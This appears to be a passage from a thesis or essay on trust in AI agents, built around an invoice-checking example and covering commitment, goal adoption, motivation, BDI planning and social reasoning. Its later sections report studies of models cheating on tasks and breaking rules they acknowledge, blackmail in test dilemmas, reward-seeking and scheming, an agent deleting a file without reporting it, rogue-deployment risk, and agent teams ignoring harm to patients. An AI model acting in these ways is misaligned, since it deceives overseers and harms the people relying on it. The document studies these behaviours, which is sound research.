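Suppose that at midnight the best choices would finish the invoices with probability 0.95, the worst with probability 0.05, and Y's policy with probability 0.86. The quotient is $(0.86 - 0.05)/(0.95 - 0.05) = 0.9$. At one o'clock the urgent job arrives and Y's probability drops to 0.32. The other two don't change, so the quotient falls to $(0.32 - 0.05)/(0.95 - 0.05) = 0.3$.

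Cano Córdoba counts an agent as *committed* along a sequence of states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ if there is a point $k$ such that, for every $i \geq k$,

$$\big(P_{\max}(s_i) > \delta_B \;\wedge\; P_{\min}(s_i) < 1-\delta_B\big) \rightarrow \rho_\pi(s_i) \geq \delta_I$$

Here $\delta_B$ is close to 0 and $\delta_I$ is fairly high. The quotient must stay high as long as the goal is neither hopeless nor practically certain. This is close to a persistent goal, but it uses probabilities instead of the agent's beliefs about success and impossibility.

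The definition is too permissive because $k$ can be the last state. If the archive breaks down for good just before morning, the goal is hopeless in that state, so the condition holds trivially and Y counts as committed even if it idled all night. The same happens if Z finishes the job. To prevent this, X should set $k$ to the moment when Y accepted the work.

The thesis tests the quotient, though not the definition of commitment, on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian. The driver was programmed to take any opportunity to hit the pedestrian. In the original sequence of events, its quotient was 0.73, but its agency averaged only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. Cano Córdoba therefore varied the circumstances, for example by making the road less slippery or removing a truck that blocked the view. Over 21 sequences, the quotient rose to 0.84 and agency to 0.50, enough to conclude that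 the behaviour looked intentional. In a comparison of three drivers, a cautious one scored 0.14, and a reckless one scored 0.53 after 100 sequences, which was inconclusive. Because the drivers were built to behave in these ways, the results illustrate the method more than they validate it.

X would have trouble applying the quotient to Y because it requires good models of the night's work and of Y's policy, and X has neither. The quotient also compares Y with the best possible agent, so poor skill lowers it just as weak commitment does. X can still borrow the idea of following the figure over time. If Y has always misread foreign currencies, its quotient will be mediocre from the first invoice. If the quotient starts at 0.9 and drops sharply at one in the morning, with the invoices no harder than before, that suggests a change in what Y is trying to do.

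## Motivation for adopting another's goal

Suppose X knows for certain that Y intends to check the invoices and won't drop the intention before morning. X still has a reason to ask *why* Y intends this. If Y wants X's future business, it loses its reason to be careful when X announces that it is closing down, whereas an agent that keeps every contract on principle would still have its reason.

### How an agent takes on a goal

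Y has no interest of its own in whether X overpays its suppliers. In *goal adoption*, an agent comes to have a goal because it believes that another agent has it. In the earlier notation, Y adopts X's goal $\varphi$ when

$$\mathrm{Pref}_Y\,\mathrm{Eventually}\,\varphi \quad\text{because}\quad \mathrm{Bel}_Y\,\mathrm{Pref}_X\,\mathrm{Eventually}\,\varphi$$

An agent adopts X's goal when it pursues that goal because X has it, and not by coincidence, but the logic has no symbol for "because". Another firm's agent might be looking for the same invoice forger for its own reasons. It would help X for a while, but X's wishes would not affect when it stopped.

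Which goal Y adopts depends on what Y believes X wants, so a wrong belief can make a helpful agent harmful. Herzig and colleagues point out that if X wants $\varphi$ but Y believes X wants $\neg\varphi$, X should not trust Y, however dependable Y is in general. For example, if Y thinks X wants everything approved so that suppliers are paid on time, Y's eagerness to please makes things worse.

### Exchange and shared goals

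In an exchange, Y adopts X's goal to get something in return. In Herzig and colleagues' example, a seller is willing to send the product if it believes that the buyer has ordered and paid, that the buyer can prove this, and that somebody might punish non-delivery. This motive fails when someone else offers more, or when Y can collect the reward without doing the work. If X pays for each invoice that Y marks as checked, Y has a reason to mark invoices without checking them. X therefore has to consider what triggers the payment and what other clients offer.

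Y may instead have a goal in common with X. Suppose Y's owner has lent X money and wants X to stay solvent. Y then adopts the goal of catching faulty invoices without needing a fee, because doing so serves that shared goal. But the owner only cares about losses big enough to threaten the loan, so Y may approve small overcharges. Once X repays the loan, Y no longer has this motive. Y might also leave the work to Z if it expects Z to do it anyway, since the owner benefits whoever finds the errors. X should find out how far the common goal extends and whether Y could reach it without making an effort.

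### Hardin and the value of future business

The political scientist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that X trusts Y when X thinks Y has an interest in taking X's interests seriously, typically because Y wants their relationship to last. Hardin called this *encapsulated interest*, since Y's own interests then include X's. Y acts on X's interests because they matter to X, not just because the two happen to want the same thing.

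A small calculation shows when such a motive holds. Y makes a profit of $v$ on each night's honest work and could save a further $s$ tonight by approving everything unread. X would notice with probability $d$ and never come back. If the chance of another job after each night is $r$, Y can expect $r/(1-r)$ further nights of work, and honest work tonight pays better when

$$d \cdot v \cdot \frac{r}{1-r} > s$$

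With $v = 10$, $s = 30$, $d = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, cheating would save Y 30 but cost it 45 in expected future profit, so Y does the work. If X reveals that it may soon bring the checking in-house, and $r$ drops to 0.5, the expected loss falls to 5. If X keeps coming back but rarely rechecks the work, so that $d$ is 0.1, the expected loss is 9. In both cases Y does better by cheating, although its skill and character have not changed.

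Annette Baier held that trust requires goodwill, so she would say that X is merely relying on Y's self-interest here. Her example is shoppers who no longer trust one another not to poison the food on the shelves and rely instead on everyone's fear of the security guards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case that ought to worry X too, even if X might not care what Baier calls it as long as the work gets done. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves enough of their interests to keep them, but the daydreaming violates another without their knowledge. On Hardin's account he can still count as trustworthy. In the calculation, $d$ is zero for any harm that X will never discover, so no amount of future business protects X against it.

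### Goodwill and norms

If agent Y has goodwill towards X, it adopts X's goal for X's sake, with nothing in return. This is close to benevolence in the ability-benevolence-integrity model. Y would protect X's interests even where X never checks. But goodwill also has the least definite limits of any motive for adopting a goal. Suppose Y handles X's invoices. Y might also wish a supplier well and hesitate to reject its invoices, or decide that X would be better off paying late and hold back a batch that X wanted to pay. So X needs to know who else Y favours, and whether Y's idea of what is good for X matches X's own.

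Goodwill also seems unnecessary in some cases. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor who finds the patient irritating and bears them little goodwill. The patient counts on the doctor to do what doctors ought to do.

This suggests that obedience to a norm is a separate ground for trust. Robert Demolombe and Emiliano Lorini, two of Herzig's co-authors, extended the motivational part of the definition of trust to cover such obedience, and so distinguished *goal-based trust* from *norm-based trust*. X counts on Y's readiness to do what X wants in goal-based trust, and on Y's obedience to the norm in norm-based trust. For example, a supplier who has never hired Y can have norm-based trust that Y won't sell its bank details, even though Y has no reason to care what the supplier wants.

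Norm-based trust fails in situations the norm doesn't cover. For example, a contract to compare each invoice with its order gives Y no reason to mention that an order looks forged. Trust can also fail when Y's owner imposes a conflicting rule, or when Y acknowledges the norm but makes an exception for itself. X therefore has to check the norm's wording and know whose rules take priority.

Hardin's account has a practical advantage for a trustor X that must delegate soon, because X can find out whether Y depends on X's business more easily than whether Y wishes X well. That dependence is enough for work that X can recheck, but it is a poor basis for giving Y access to files that X can't monitor, where X needs Y to have goodwill or a norm that Y actually obeys.

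### Motivation in a BDI agent

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent can intend to check invoices without any record of why. In *Coalition Formation Through Motivation and Trust* (2003), Nathan Griffiths and Michael Luck proposed filling this gap by adding motivations to the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Motivations in this design last longer than goals, and their strength varies with the situation. They give rise to goals and affect which goals the agent thinks are worth pursuing. An agent cooperates when another agent's goal serves its own motivations.

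If Y had this design, it might have one motivation to earn income and another to keep its regular clients. After a week without work, the motivation to earn income would be strong, and Y would accept almost any job. After a busy week, Y might turn down a stranger but still accept work from X. An engineer with access to Y could see why it took the invoices and predict what would change its decision.

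Griffiths and Luck represent trust separately, as a number between 0 and 1. According to *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016), these numbers are meaningful only in comparison with each other. X can use them to rank Y above Z, but a value of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of success, and X can't tell from it which of Y's motivations the ranking depends on.

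### What the motive predicts

Agents with any of the four motives check the invoices in the same way on an ordinary night, but they behave differently when something unusual happens. For example, X's bank might freeze X's accounts at midnight, so that X can't pay Y. Or Y might come across an old contract showing that X has overpaid a supplier for a year, a matter outside Y's job.

| Why Y took the job | X can no longer pay Y | Y finds the old overpayments |
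|---|---|---|
| For the fee | Stops | Keeps quiet, unless X pays for tips |
| Its owner has lent X money | Carries on | Reports them if they are big enough to affect the loan |
| Goodwill towards X | Carries on | Reports them |
| It obeys its contract | Carries on if the contract still binds it | Keeps quiet if the contract doesn't mention them |

X would get no evidence from a hundred ordinary nights about which row describes Y. X can test a few unusual cases but must extrapolate to the rest, using Y's motive as a guide.

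The same problem arises in machine learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. This behavior was indistinguishable from pursuing the coin until someone moved the coin.

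An agent's motivation is even harder to judge when the agent knows it is being tested. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) compares this situation to *King Lear*, in which the king divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters love him, and the daughters know he is evaluating them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that good behaviour carries over to new cases better when a model is also taught the reasons for it. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, behaved badly in 22% of runs in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing someone. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

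The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This worked equally well with a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the model never had to act in those conversations. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

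The "reasoning" in these examples was the explanation the assistant gave to the user, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model acts for the reasons it learned to give. It does suggest that a trustor should be wary of an agent whose good record comes entirely from cases like those in its training.

### What a language-model agent has in place of a motive

A language-model agent may or may not have motives, but anyone relying on it still needs some basis for predicting whether it will adopt their goal. The candidates are its training, its instructions, and the interests of the companies behind it.

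Much of the training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader, often another program, scores the model's outputs, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. In one of their examples, a model answered 4 when someone asked it for a random odd number and a stray piece of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones.

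To measure the tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite contents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature $f$, such as a certain way of writing code, and some authority $D$, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce $f$:

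$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy writes code that way 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the authority instead would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did.

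The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), proposes that rewarding outcomes is the main cause. The trend fits that hypothesis, but it comes from a single training run of a model OpenAI has long since replaced, and there was no comparison run that rewarded something else.

An agent could earn high scores for reasons other than seeking reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also considers "schemers", which pursue reward only because it serves their own long-term goal. A schemer could behave exactly like a reward-seeker throughout training, then behave differently when a better way to reach its long-term goal appeared.

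Such agents usually receive norms as instructions, which they don't always obey. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks. Instructions that explicitly prohibited cheating and warned that it meant failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after an instruction not to.

An agent may break a rule even when it knows the rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out prohibited actions after raising concerns about them, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions. AISI, the British institute that ran the tests, had not prompted any model to cheat. In the logic's terms, these models seemed to believe they had an obligation but did not form the matching intention.

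Hardin's account fits Y's operator, the firm that runs Y, better than it fits Y. The operator loses money if X leaves, while the developer, which sells the underlying model to thousands of operators, would hardly notice. But the operator's wish to keep X as a client can affect tonight's work only through what the operator does to Y, such as choosing a better model or writing clearer instructions. If the operator has told Y to process as many invoices per hour as possible, Y may skim X's invoices even though the operator wants to keep X. X should ask about Y's instructions as well as the operator's incentives.

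### What cheating shows about motive

An agent that cheats has usually put appearing to succeed ahead of the trustor's purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Google had much the same commercial reasons to want both of its models to be honest, so a developer's interests evidently don't determine how its models behave. Small differences between models mean little because each estimate is rough. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

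Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent may have cared only about freeing space, or it may have failed to work out that anyone needed the file. X would want to know which, because better information about who uses each file would help only with the second problem.

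Even cheating that looks deliberate doesn't reveal the motive. Højmark and colleagues stress that cheating and reward-seeking do not imply each other. A model may cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about rewards, and a reward-seeker may behave perfectly because it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. A cheating rate of 0.8% is therefore good evidence of how the agent behaves in situations like the 25 scenarios, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it believed nobody was grading it.

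How often an agent defects also depends on what the agents around it do. Durante's paper on trust quotes a design for cooperative agents in which each one becomes more likely to defect if most of its neighbours do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a similar effect that nobody had designed, in experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of the others.

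If Y becomes dishonest this easily, X can't treat honesty as a fixed property of Y. X would do well to keep Y from seeing other agents' bad work, including work X has already caught and rejected.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the claim that cheating on small tasks is a warning about more serious ones. Whether this is true may depend on what the agent has learned that cheating means. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an experiment in which Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage research and cooperate with bad actors. When the training presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the other bad behaviour did not appear.

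### Trusting an agent because it can't do much harm

X may feel safe giving Y access to its bank details simply because Y is too unskilled to misuse them. In a related pilot assessment, METR examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run outside the company's control.

URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises the finding that, in February and March 2026, agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one, but not to make it highly robust. If the agents may already have had a motive, confidence that it wouldn't last has to rest largely on the limits of what they could do.

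Y's limited ability can be a good reason for X to be confident. The limit protects X whatever Y's motives are, and X can test for it more easily than for goodwill. But this protection lasts only until Y's owner installs a better model, which X may welcome because it catches more faulty invoices. X then has to decide again whether Y should have the bank details, and can infer little from its experience with the old model about what the new one would do with them.

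## Practical reasoning, planning and social interaction as requirements

Judgements about willingness, persistence and motivation presuppose an agent capable of practical reasoning, planning and social interaction. A thermostat may be very good at keeping a room at 19 degrees, but it makes no sense to ask why it adopted that goal or whether it might change its mind. If Y lacks these capacities, X may still be wise to use it, but X's questions about Y's intentions either have no answer or are really about Y's owner.

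### What each part presupposes

Competence presupposes the least. A nightly script can compare each invoice with its order and flag the mismatches without reasoning about anything.

A willing agent must be able to form an intention, which takes *practical reasoning*, or reasoning about what to do. Persistence seems to require *planning*, because the agent has to keep its intention and find another plan if the first one fails. Finally, to adopt X's goal, Y has to find out what the goal is and represent it as X's, which seems to require *social interaction*.

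The script has no intentions, so the claim about willingness seems safe. If somebody added the line "intention: check invoices" to its settings file but no part of the program used it, it would be odd to count that line as an intention, since deleting it would change nothing. An intention has to affect what the agent does next. The script's owner does have intentions, and X's doubts about willingness become doubts about whether the owner will switch the script off.

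The claim about persistence is weaker. A script can try the archive every five minutes, give up after ten failures and then e-mail X. It persists, stops for a good reason and reports that it has stopped, all without planning. It fails only when something happens that its author didn't foresee, for example when the archive responds normally but delivers last year's files. Planning is therefore necessary only for situations that nobody prepared for, and merely useful otherwise. If X gets the same kind of invoice from the same 20 suppliers every night, the script may even be the better choice, since X can read all of it.

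By definition, goal adoption requires Y to represent X's goal, but it doesn't require communication. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mentions that young children can see that somebody wants to get into a cabinet and will open it for them without either of them speaking. Y could likewise notice a pile of unchecked invoices in a shared folder and guess what X wants. But Y might guess wrongly, and X can't correct a guess it doesn't know about.

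Communication also lets an agent refuse. In *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) call refusal an important requirement for trust when the agent knows that a goal would violate some critical condition, such as the law. Refusal also matters for ordinary jobs, because if Y accepts every job, including two eight-hour jobs for the same night, X learns nothing from Y's acceptance of any one of them.

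### One cycle of a BDI agent

A belief-desire-intention agent has an explicit procedure for practical reasoning. Castelfranchi, Chella and colleagues, in *Endowing Robots with Self-Modeling Abilities for Trustful Human-Robot Interactions*, divide it into deliberation, which settles what to intend, and means-ends reasoning, which settles how to bring it about. Let $B$, $D$ and $I$ be the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, $\rho$ what it has just perceived, $A$ the actions it can perform and $\pi$ its plan. A standard version of the cycle begins

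$$\begin{aligned}
B &\leftarrow \mathrm{revise}(B,\rho) \\
D &\leftarrow \mathrm{options}(B,I) \\
I &\leftarrow \mathrm{filter}(B,D,I) \\
\pi &\leftarrow \mathrm{plan}(B,I,A)
\end{aligned}$$

At ten in the evening, Y receives X's request and revises its beliefs. It now believes that there are 500 invoices, each takes a minute, X needs the results by eight, and the archive is online. Y's options are X's job and a four-hour job for another client. Y has 600 minutes, which isn't enough for both, so it has to choose, and it chooses X's job.

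The old intentions appear on the right-hand side of the third line because they limit which new ones the agent can adopt. The philosopher Michael Bratman emphasized this in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he treated intentions as parts of larger plans. The *Primer* lists several roles that intentions play in his account, including providing a "screen of admissibility" for other intentions. If the other client asks again at eleven, Y doesn't have to compare the two jobs again. X's invoices still need 440 of the remaining 540 minutes, so a four-hour job doesn't fit, though a one-hour job would.

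An intention also gives the agent a problem to solve. Once Y has decided to check the invoices, it has to work out how, which is the fourth line. It might plan to fetch each file, match it with its order and flag any discrepancy. Bratman stressed that such plans are usually partial. At ten o'clock, Y can leave open how it will handle handwritten invoices, and decide when it finds one.

Y then carries out a step, looks at the result and revises its beliefs again. It stops if it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. Otherwise it checks whether the rest of the plan still works. If the archive goes offline at one o'clock, for example, the plan no longer works. But the suppliers also e-mailed their invoices to X, so Y keeps the intention and makes a new plan that starts from X's mailbox. Y may also reconsider the intention itself, and how readily it does so depends on its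 commitment strategy.

If X could see the separate steps, they would help X find out what went wrong on a bad night. Y may have believed that the deadline was noon, preferred the other job, found no way around the broken archive, or failed to notice that it had broken.

Bratman's account also implies a risk to third parties, because an agent need not intend everything it expects to cause. Y may expect that fetching 500 files will slow the archive down for everyone else. Y doesn't intend this, and won't try to slow the archive down if it stays fast. But if it does slow down, other users still get slower service, and nobody could have predicted that from a complete list of Y's intentions.

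### A robot that models its own abilities

Castelfranchi and Falcone worked with three researchers from the University of Palermo on a robot that can say why an action failed. They programmed NAO, a small humanoid robot, in Jason, a language for BDI agents. Their idea was to attach to each action the beliefs on which it depends. If $\gamma_i$ is an action and $B_i$ is the relevant part of the robot's beliefs, the whole task becomes

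$$\alpha = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} (\gamma_i \circ B_i)$$

where $\circ$ pairs an action with its beliefs.

The robot had to carry a box to a given place, which meant finding the box, grasping it and walking to the place while holding it. Walking was linked to beliefs about the battery's charge and the minimum charge needed, and holding to a belief about whether the box had fallen. If the charge was too low, the robot announced that its battery was exhausted and asked to recharge. It also reported if it had lost its grip.

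An invoice checker built this way could report to X that the archive had been offline since one o'clock, while a simpler one would report only that it had failed. It could also check the conditions before accepting the job, which would give it some of the self-confidence on Castelfranchi and Falcone's list.

Castelfranchi and colleagues claim that self-modelling is an essential component of interactions based on trust. The case study is too small to show that it is essential. It covers only the simplest kind of delegation, in which the robot does exactly what it is told. The programmers also assigned the goal in code, so there was no human partner whose trust could rise or fall. An ordinary script could contain the same two rules, but the design attaches conditions to every action, so the programmer is less likely to forget a condition. The robot still can't explain a failure whose cause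 nobody represented.

### Planning with a model of other agents

So far Y has planned as though it were alone. In *social planning*, an agent plans with an explicit model of the others it deals with, including their goals, intentions, beliefs and possible actions. Abbass and colleagues introduce a version by Tim Miller, Adrian Pearce and Liz Sonenberg that combines such a model with automated planning.

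Suppose that at three in the morning Y discovers that X's price list is out of date. Call this fact $p$. A social planner can treat telling X as an action like any other, with a precondition and an effect:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{precondition:}\quad & \mathrm{Bel}_Y\,p \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Bel}_Y\,\neg\mathrm{Bel}_X\,p \\
\text{effect:}\quad & \mathrm{Bel}_Y\,\mathrm{Bel}_X\,p
\end{aligned}$$

Y sends the message only if it thinks X doesn't already know. Afterwards it believes X knows, which is reasonable if X reads its messages.

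An agent's beliefs about what other agents believe matter even more when they share the work. If Y thinks that Z is checking the foreign invoices, and Z thinks that Y is, neither checks them, even though each has a sensible plan given what it believes about the other.

Other agents' choices make planning difficult. Miller, Pearce and Sonenberg handle this by treating those agents' actions as uncertain outcomes of the planning agent's own action, so that a single-agent planner can solve the problem. The number of cases still grows quickly. If X and Z can each respond to every step in three ways, there are nine outcomes per step and $9^5 = 59{,}049$ possible histories after five steps. If Y knows enough about their goals to narrow this to two plausible outcomes per step, there are only 32. A model of other agents' goals therefore lets an agent plan with less computation and more consideration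 for others.

Whether X needs a social planner depends on how it delegates. If X specifies every step, Y can follow the steps without any idea of what X wants. Conte (1999), in *Artificial social intelligence*, was interested in the opposite extreme, *open delegation*, in which the trustor sets a goal and the trustee decides how to reach it. If the goal is that no faulty invoice gets paid, Y could block all payments, which would achieve the goal as stated but ruin X's relations with its suppliers.

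Conte concludes that open delegation requires wider trust, including trust that the agent won't harm goals outside the task. An agent that deserves this trust must be able to check its own plan for such interference, judge realistically what it can manage, and turn to its user when it can't resolve a conflict alone. But she also points out that an assistant isn't much use if it consults its user at every step, and that the designers she discusses were restricting autonomy in response to a demand for more of it.

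An agent that can plan for X to learn that the price list is out of date can use the same abilities to plan for X never to find out, so being able to plan socially does not make an agent honest.

### Durante's and Floridi's lists

Durante compiled ten features of autonomous agents, mostly from two surveys published in 1996, and argued that they fit the socio-cognitive account of trust fairly well. The right-hand column below compares them with the parts of trustworthiness.

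| Feature | Meaning | Closest part |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Chooses between alternatives in ways that users can't fully predict | Willingness |
| Persistence | Keeps its internal state during and after the task | Persistence, in one sense |
| Vitality | Resolves abnormal situations that threaten that state | Persistence, in one sense |
| Organisation | Divides up the task among its own components | Willingness, as readiness to start |
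| Proactivity | Creates new situations, for example by asking other agents to step in | Competence |
| Reactivity | Changes its state when it interacts with its surroundings | Competence |
| Communication | Cooperates, shares resources and learns through contact with other agents | Motivation, since it can learn others' goals |
| Mobility | Moves around a network to change its state or its partners | None; it affects opportunity |
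| Benevolence | Does everything the task requires, undeterred by outside stimuli | Persistence |
| Truthfulness | Gives other agents true information | None |

"Benevolence" here means sticking to the task, so an agent could have it and be indifferent to X. Durante relates the first five features to internal attribution and the other five to external attribution, but truthfulness and benevolence in this sense are surely qualities of the agent, not of its circumstances. The list also omits skill at the job, so an agent could have all ten features and still misread every amount in a foreign currency.

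Some features are clearly optional. Y can check invoices without moving around a network, though agents that could do so were a popular idea in the 1990s. Durante's scheme allows for this, since the trustor rates from 0 to 1 how probable each feature is, how much it matters to the goal, and how well the trustor can ascertain it.

More initiative isn't always better, either. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of initiative for agents that act before anyone asks: preparing material, suggesting it for review, and acting without confirmation. In a study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after an agent made one choice of level that the person didn't want, even if the work was correct, and did not necessarily recover when the agent returned to the preferred level. In separate simulations of 23 combinations of model and control program, agents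 that did more useful work were only slightly better at choosing the right level (a correlation of 0.34). The agents had particular trouble putting off work that competed with what the user was doing.

*What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* quotes Luciano Floridi's criteria for an agent, which are fewer and more abstract. An agent and its environment can act on each other (interactivity), the agent can change state without responding directly to an interaction (autonomy), and interactions can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability).

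A plain thermostat passes only the first of these tests. Add a clock that turns the heating down at midnight, and it passes the second. If it also learns from the times when people turn the dial, it passes all three. Yet this thermostat still can't be willing or adopt anybody's goal, so Floridi's criteria aren't sufficient for the four-part account. They aren't necessary either. A BDI agent with fixed rules may revise its beliefs and intentions all night without changing the rules themselves. That makes it unadaptable by Floridi's definition, though X can sensibly ask whether it is willing. (Floridi ties the criteria to what an observer chooses to take into account. To someone who can't see Y's beliefs, a change in them might look like a change of rules.)

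Adaptability can make an agent harder to trust. Durante draws on work by Grodzinsky and colleagues to distinguish an agent that changes the value of a variable from one that rewrites its own code. When an agent rewrites its own code, it is hard to say whether the trustor is still dealing with the same agent, and so whether its past record is still a reason to trust it.

A trustor may also reasonably want three things that are at most partly mental capacities: compensation if the agent does harm, an explanation of what it did, and verification beforehand that it behaves properly in all the situations that matter. Courts and insurers handle compensation and the developer handles verification, so only explanation requires much from the agent itself. The nightly script does very well on all three. Its few lines are easy to verify and show everything it does, and X knows whom to sue for compensation.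 With a more elaborate agent, X has more to ask about and the answers are harder to check.

### How far language-model agents have these capacities

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the example of Smallville, a simulated town where language-model agents choose what to do by observing, reflecting and planning. This process resembles the belief-desire-intention (BDI) cycle, but it does not guarantee a role for intentions.

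Developers have begun to add one. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), the agent keeps a record of each pending intention. The record contains the objective, the observations behind it, whether the intention recurs and sometimes a condition for acting. The intention stays pending until the agent resolves it, even if nobody mentions it again. When the control program clears old observations, it keeps those linked to a pending intention. With such a record, Y would be less likely to lose X's instruction halfway through the night.

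The design in *Use and Disuse* (2026) has the model keep a stack of purposes, with the broadest at the bottom. Each purpose has a reason and definite conditions for success and failure. A setback counts as neither, so the agent keeps the purpose and tries to recover. This closely resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal. But the rules for the stack are instructions to a language model, which may not follow them.

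*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that large language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. A record of intentions doesn't refute that finding. X can still check whether deleting the record changes what Y does, a test that the idle line in the script's settings failed.

Models differ widely in planning ability. On *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests long tasks with very large sets of tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in June, and most other models scored below 60%. Google has since released Gemini 4, so 77% is no longer a good guide to how well the best models perform. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) compared 12 models and found that newer proprietary models were the best at long plans, while open-source models were fragile when tools were unreliable or a task had feasibility constraints.

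According to *PlanningBench* (2026), plans often fail because they are inconsistent overall, rather than because the model has completely misunderstood the task. Y might allow a sensible amount of time for each batch of invoices but produce a plan that takes twelve hours when the night shift lasts ten. X could catch this by asking for the plan and adding up the hours.

Social reasoning looks weaker, at least where interests conflict. *Theory of Scene* (2026) includes a test of whether language-model agents can predict which target another agent will choose. They were right more than 70% of the time when the agents were cooperating, but about 30% of the time when they were competing. Seeing the other agent's past choices didn't help. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, since a competitor has reason to be unpredictable. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*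 (2026) cites a benchmark in which these agents coordinate well on conditions they can observe but struggle with their partners' beliefs and intentions. It proposes a shared register in which agents record, monitor and retire their intentions. One agent could then check whether another still has a job, but only if the other keeps its entry honest and up to date.

Models can also influence what others believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), an agent has to give characters in a simulated building particular beliefs without persuading them in conversation. It controls what each character sees by sending them to different rooms. Models were generally worse at this than at answering questions about beliefs, but the difference may be disappearing in recent models. The skill that helps Y keep X informed would also help Y mislead X.

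### Capable agents in an unsafe team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged, the average cost would be at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals, and the task description said that a missed case was fatal.

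Each team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of nine Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than a single agent did. Agents that noticed a problem often treated it as somebody else's or explained it away.

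Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence for their explanation but not proof, because runs in which an agent tests the program may differ from the rest in other ways.

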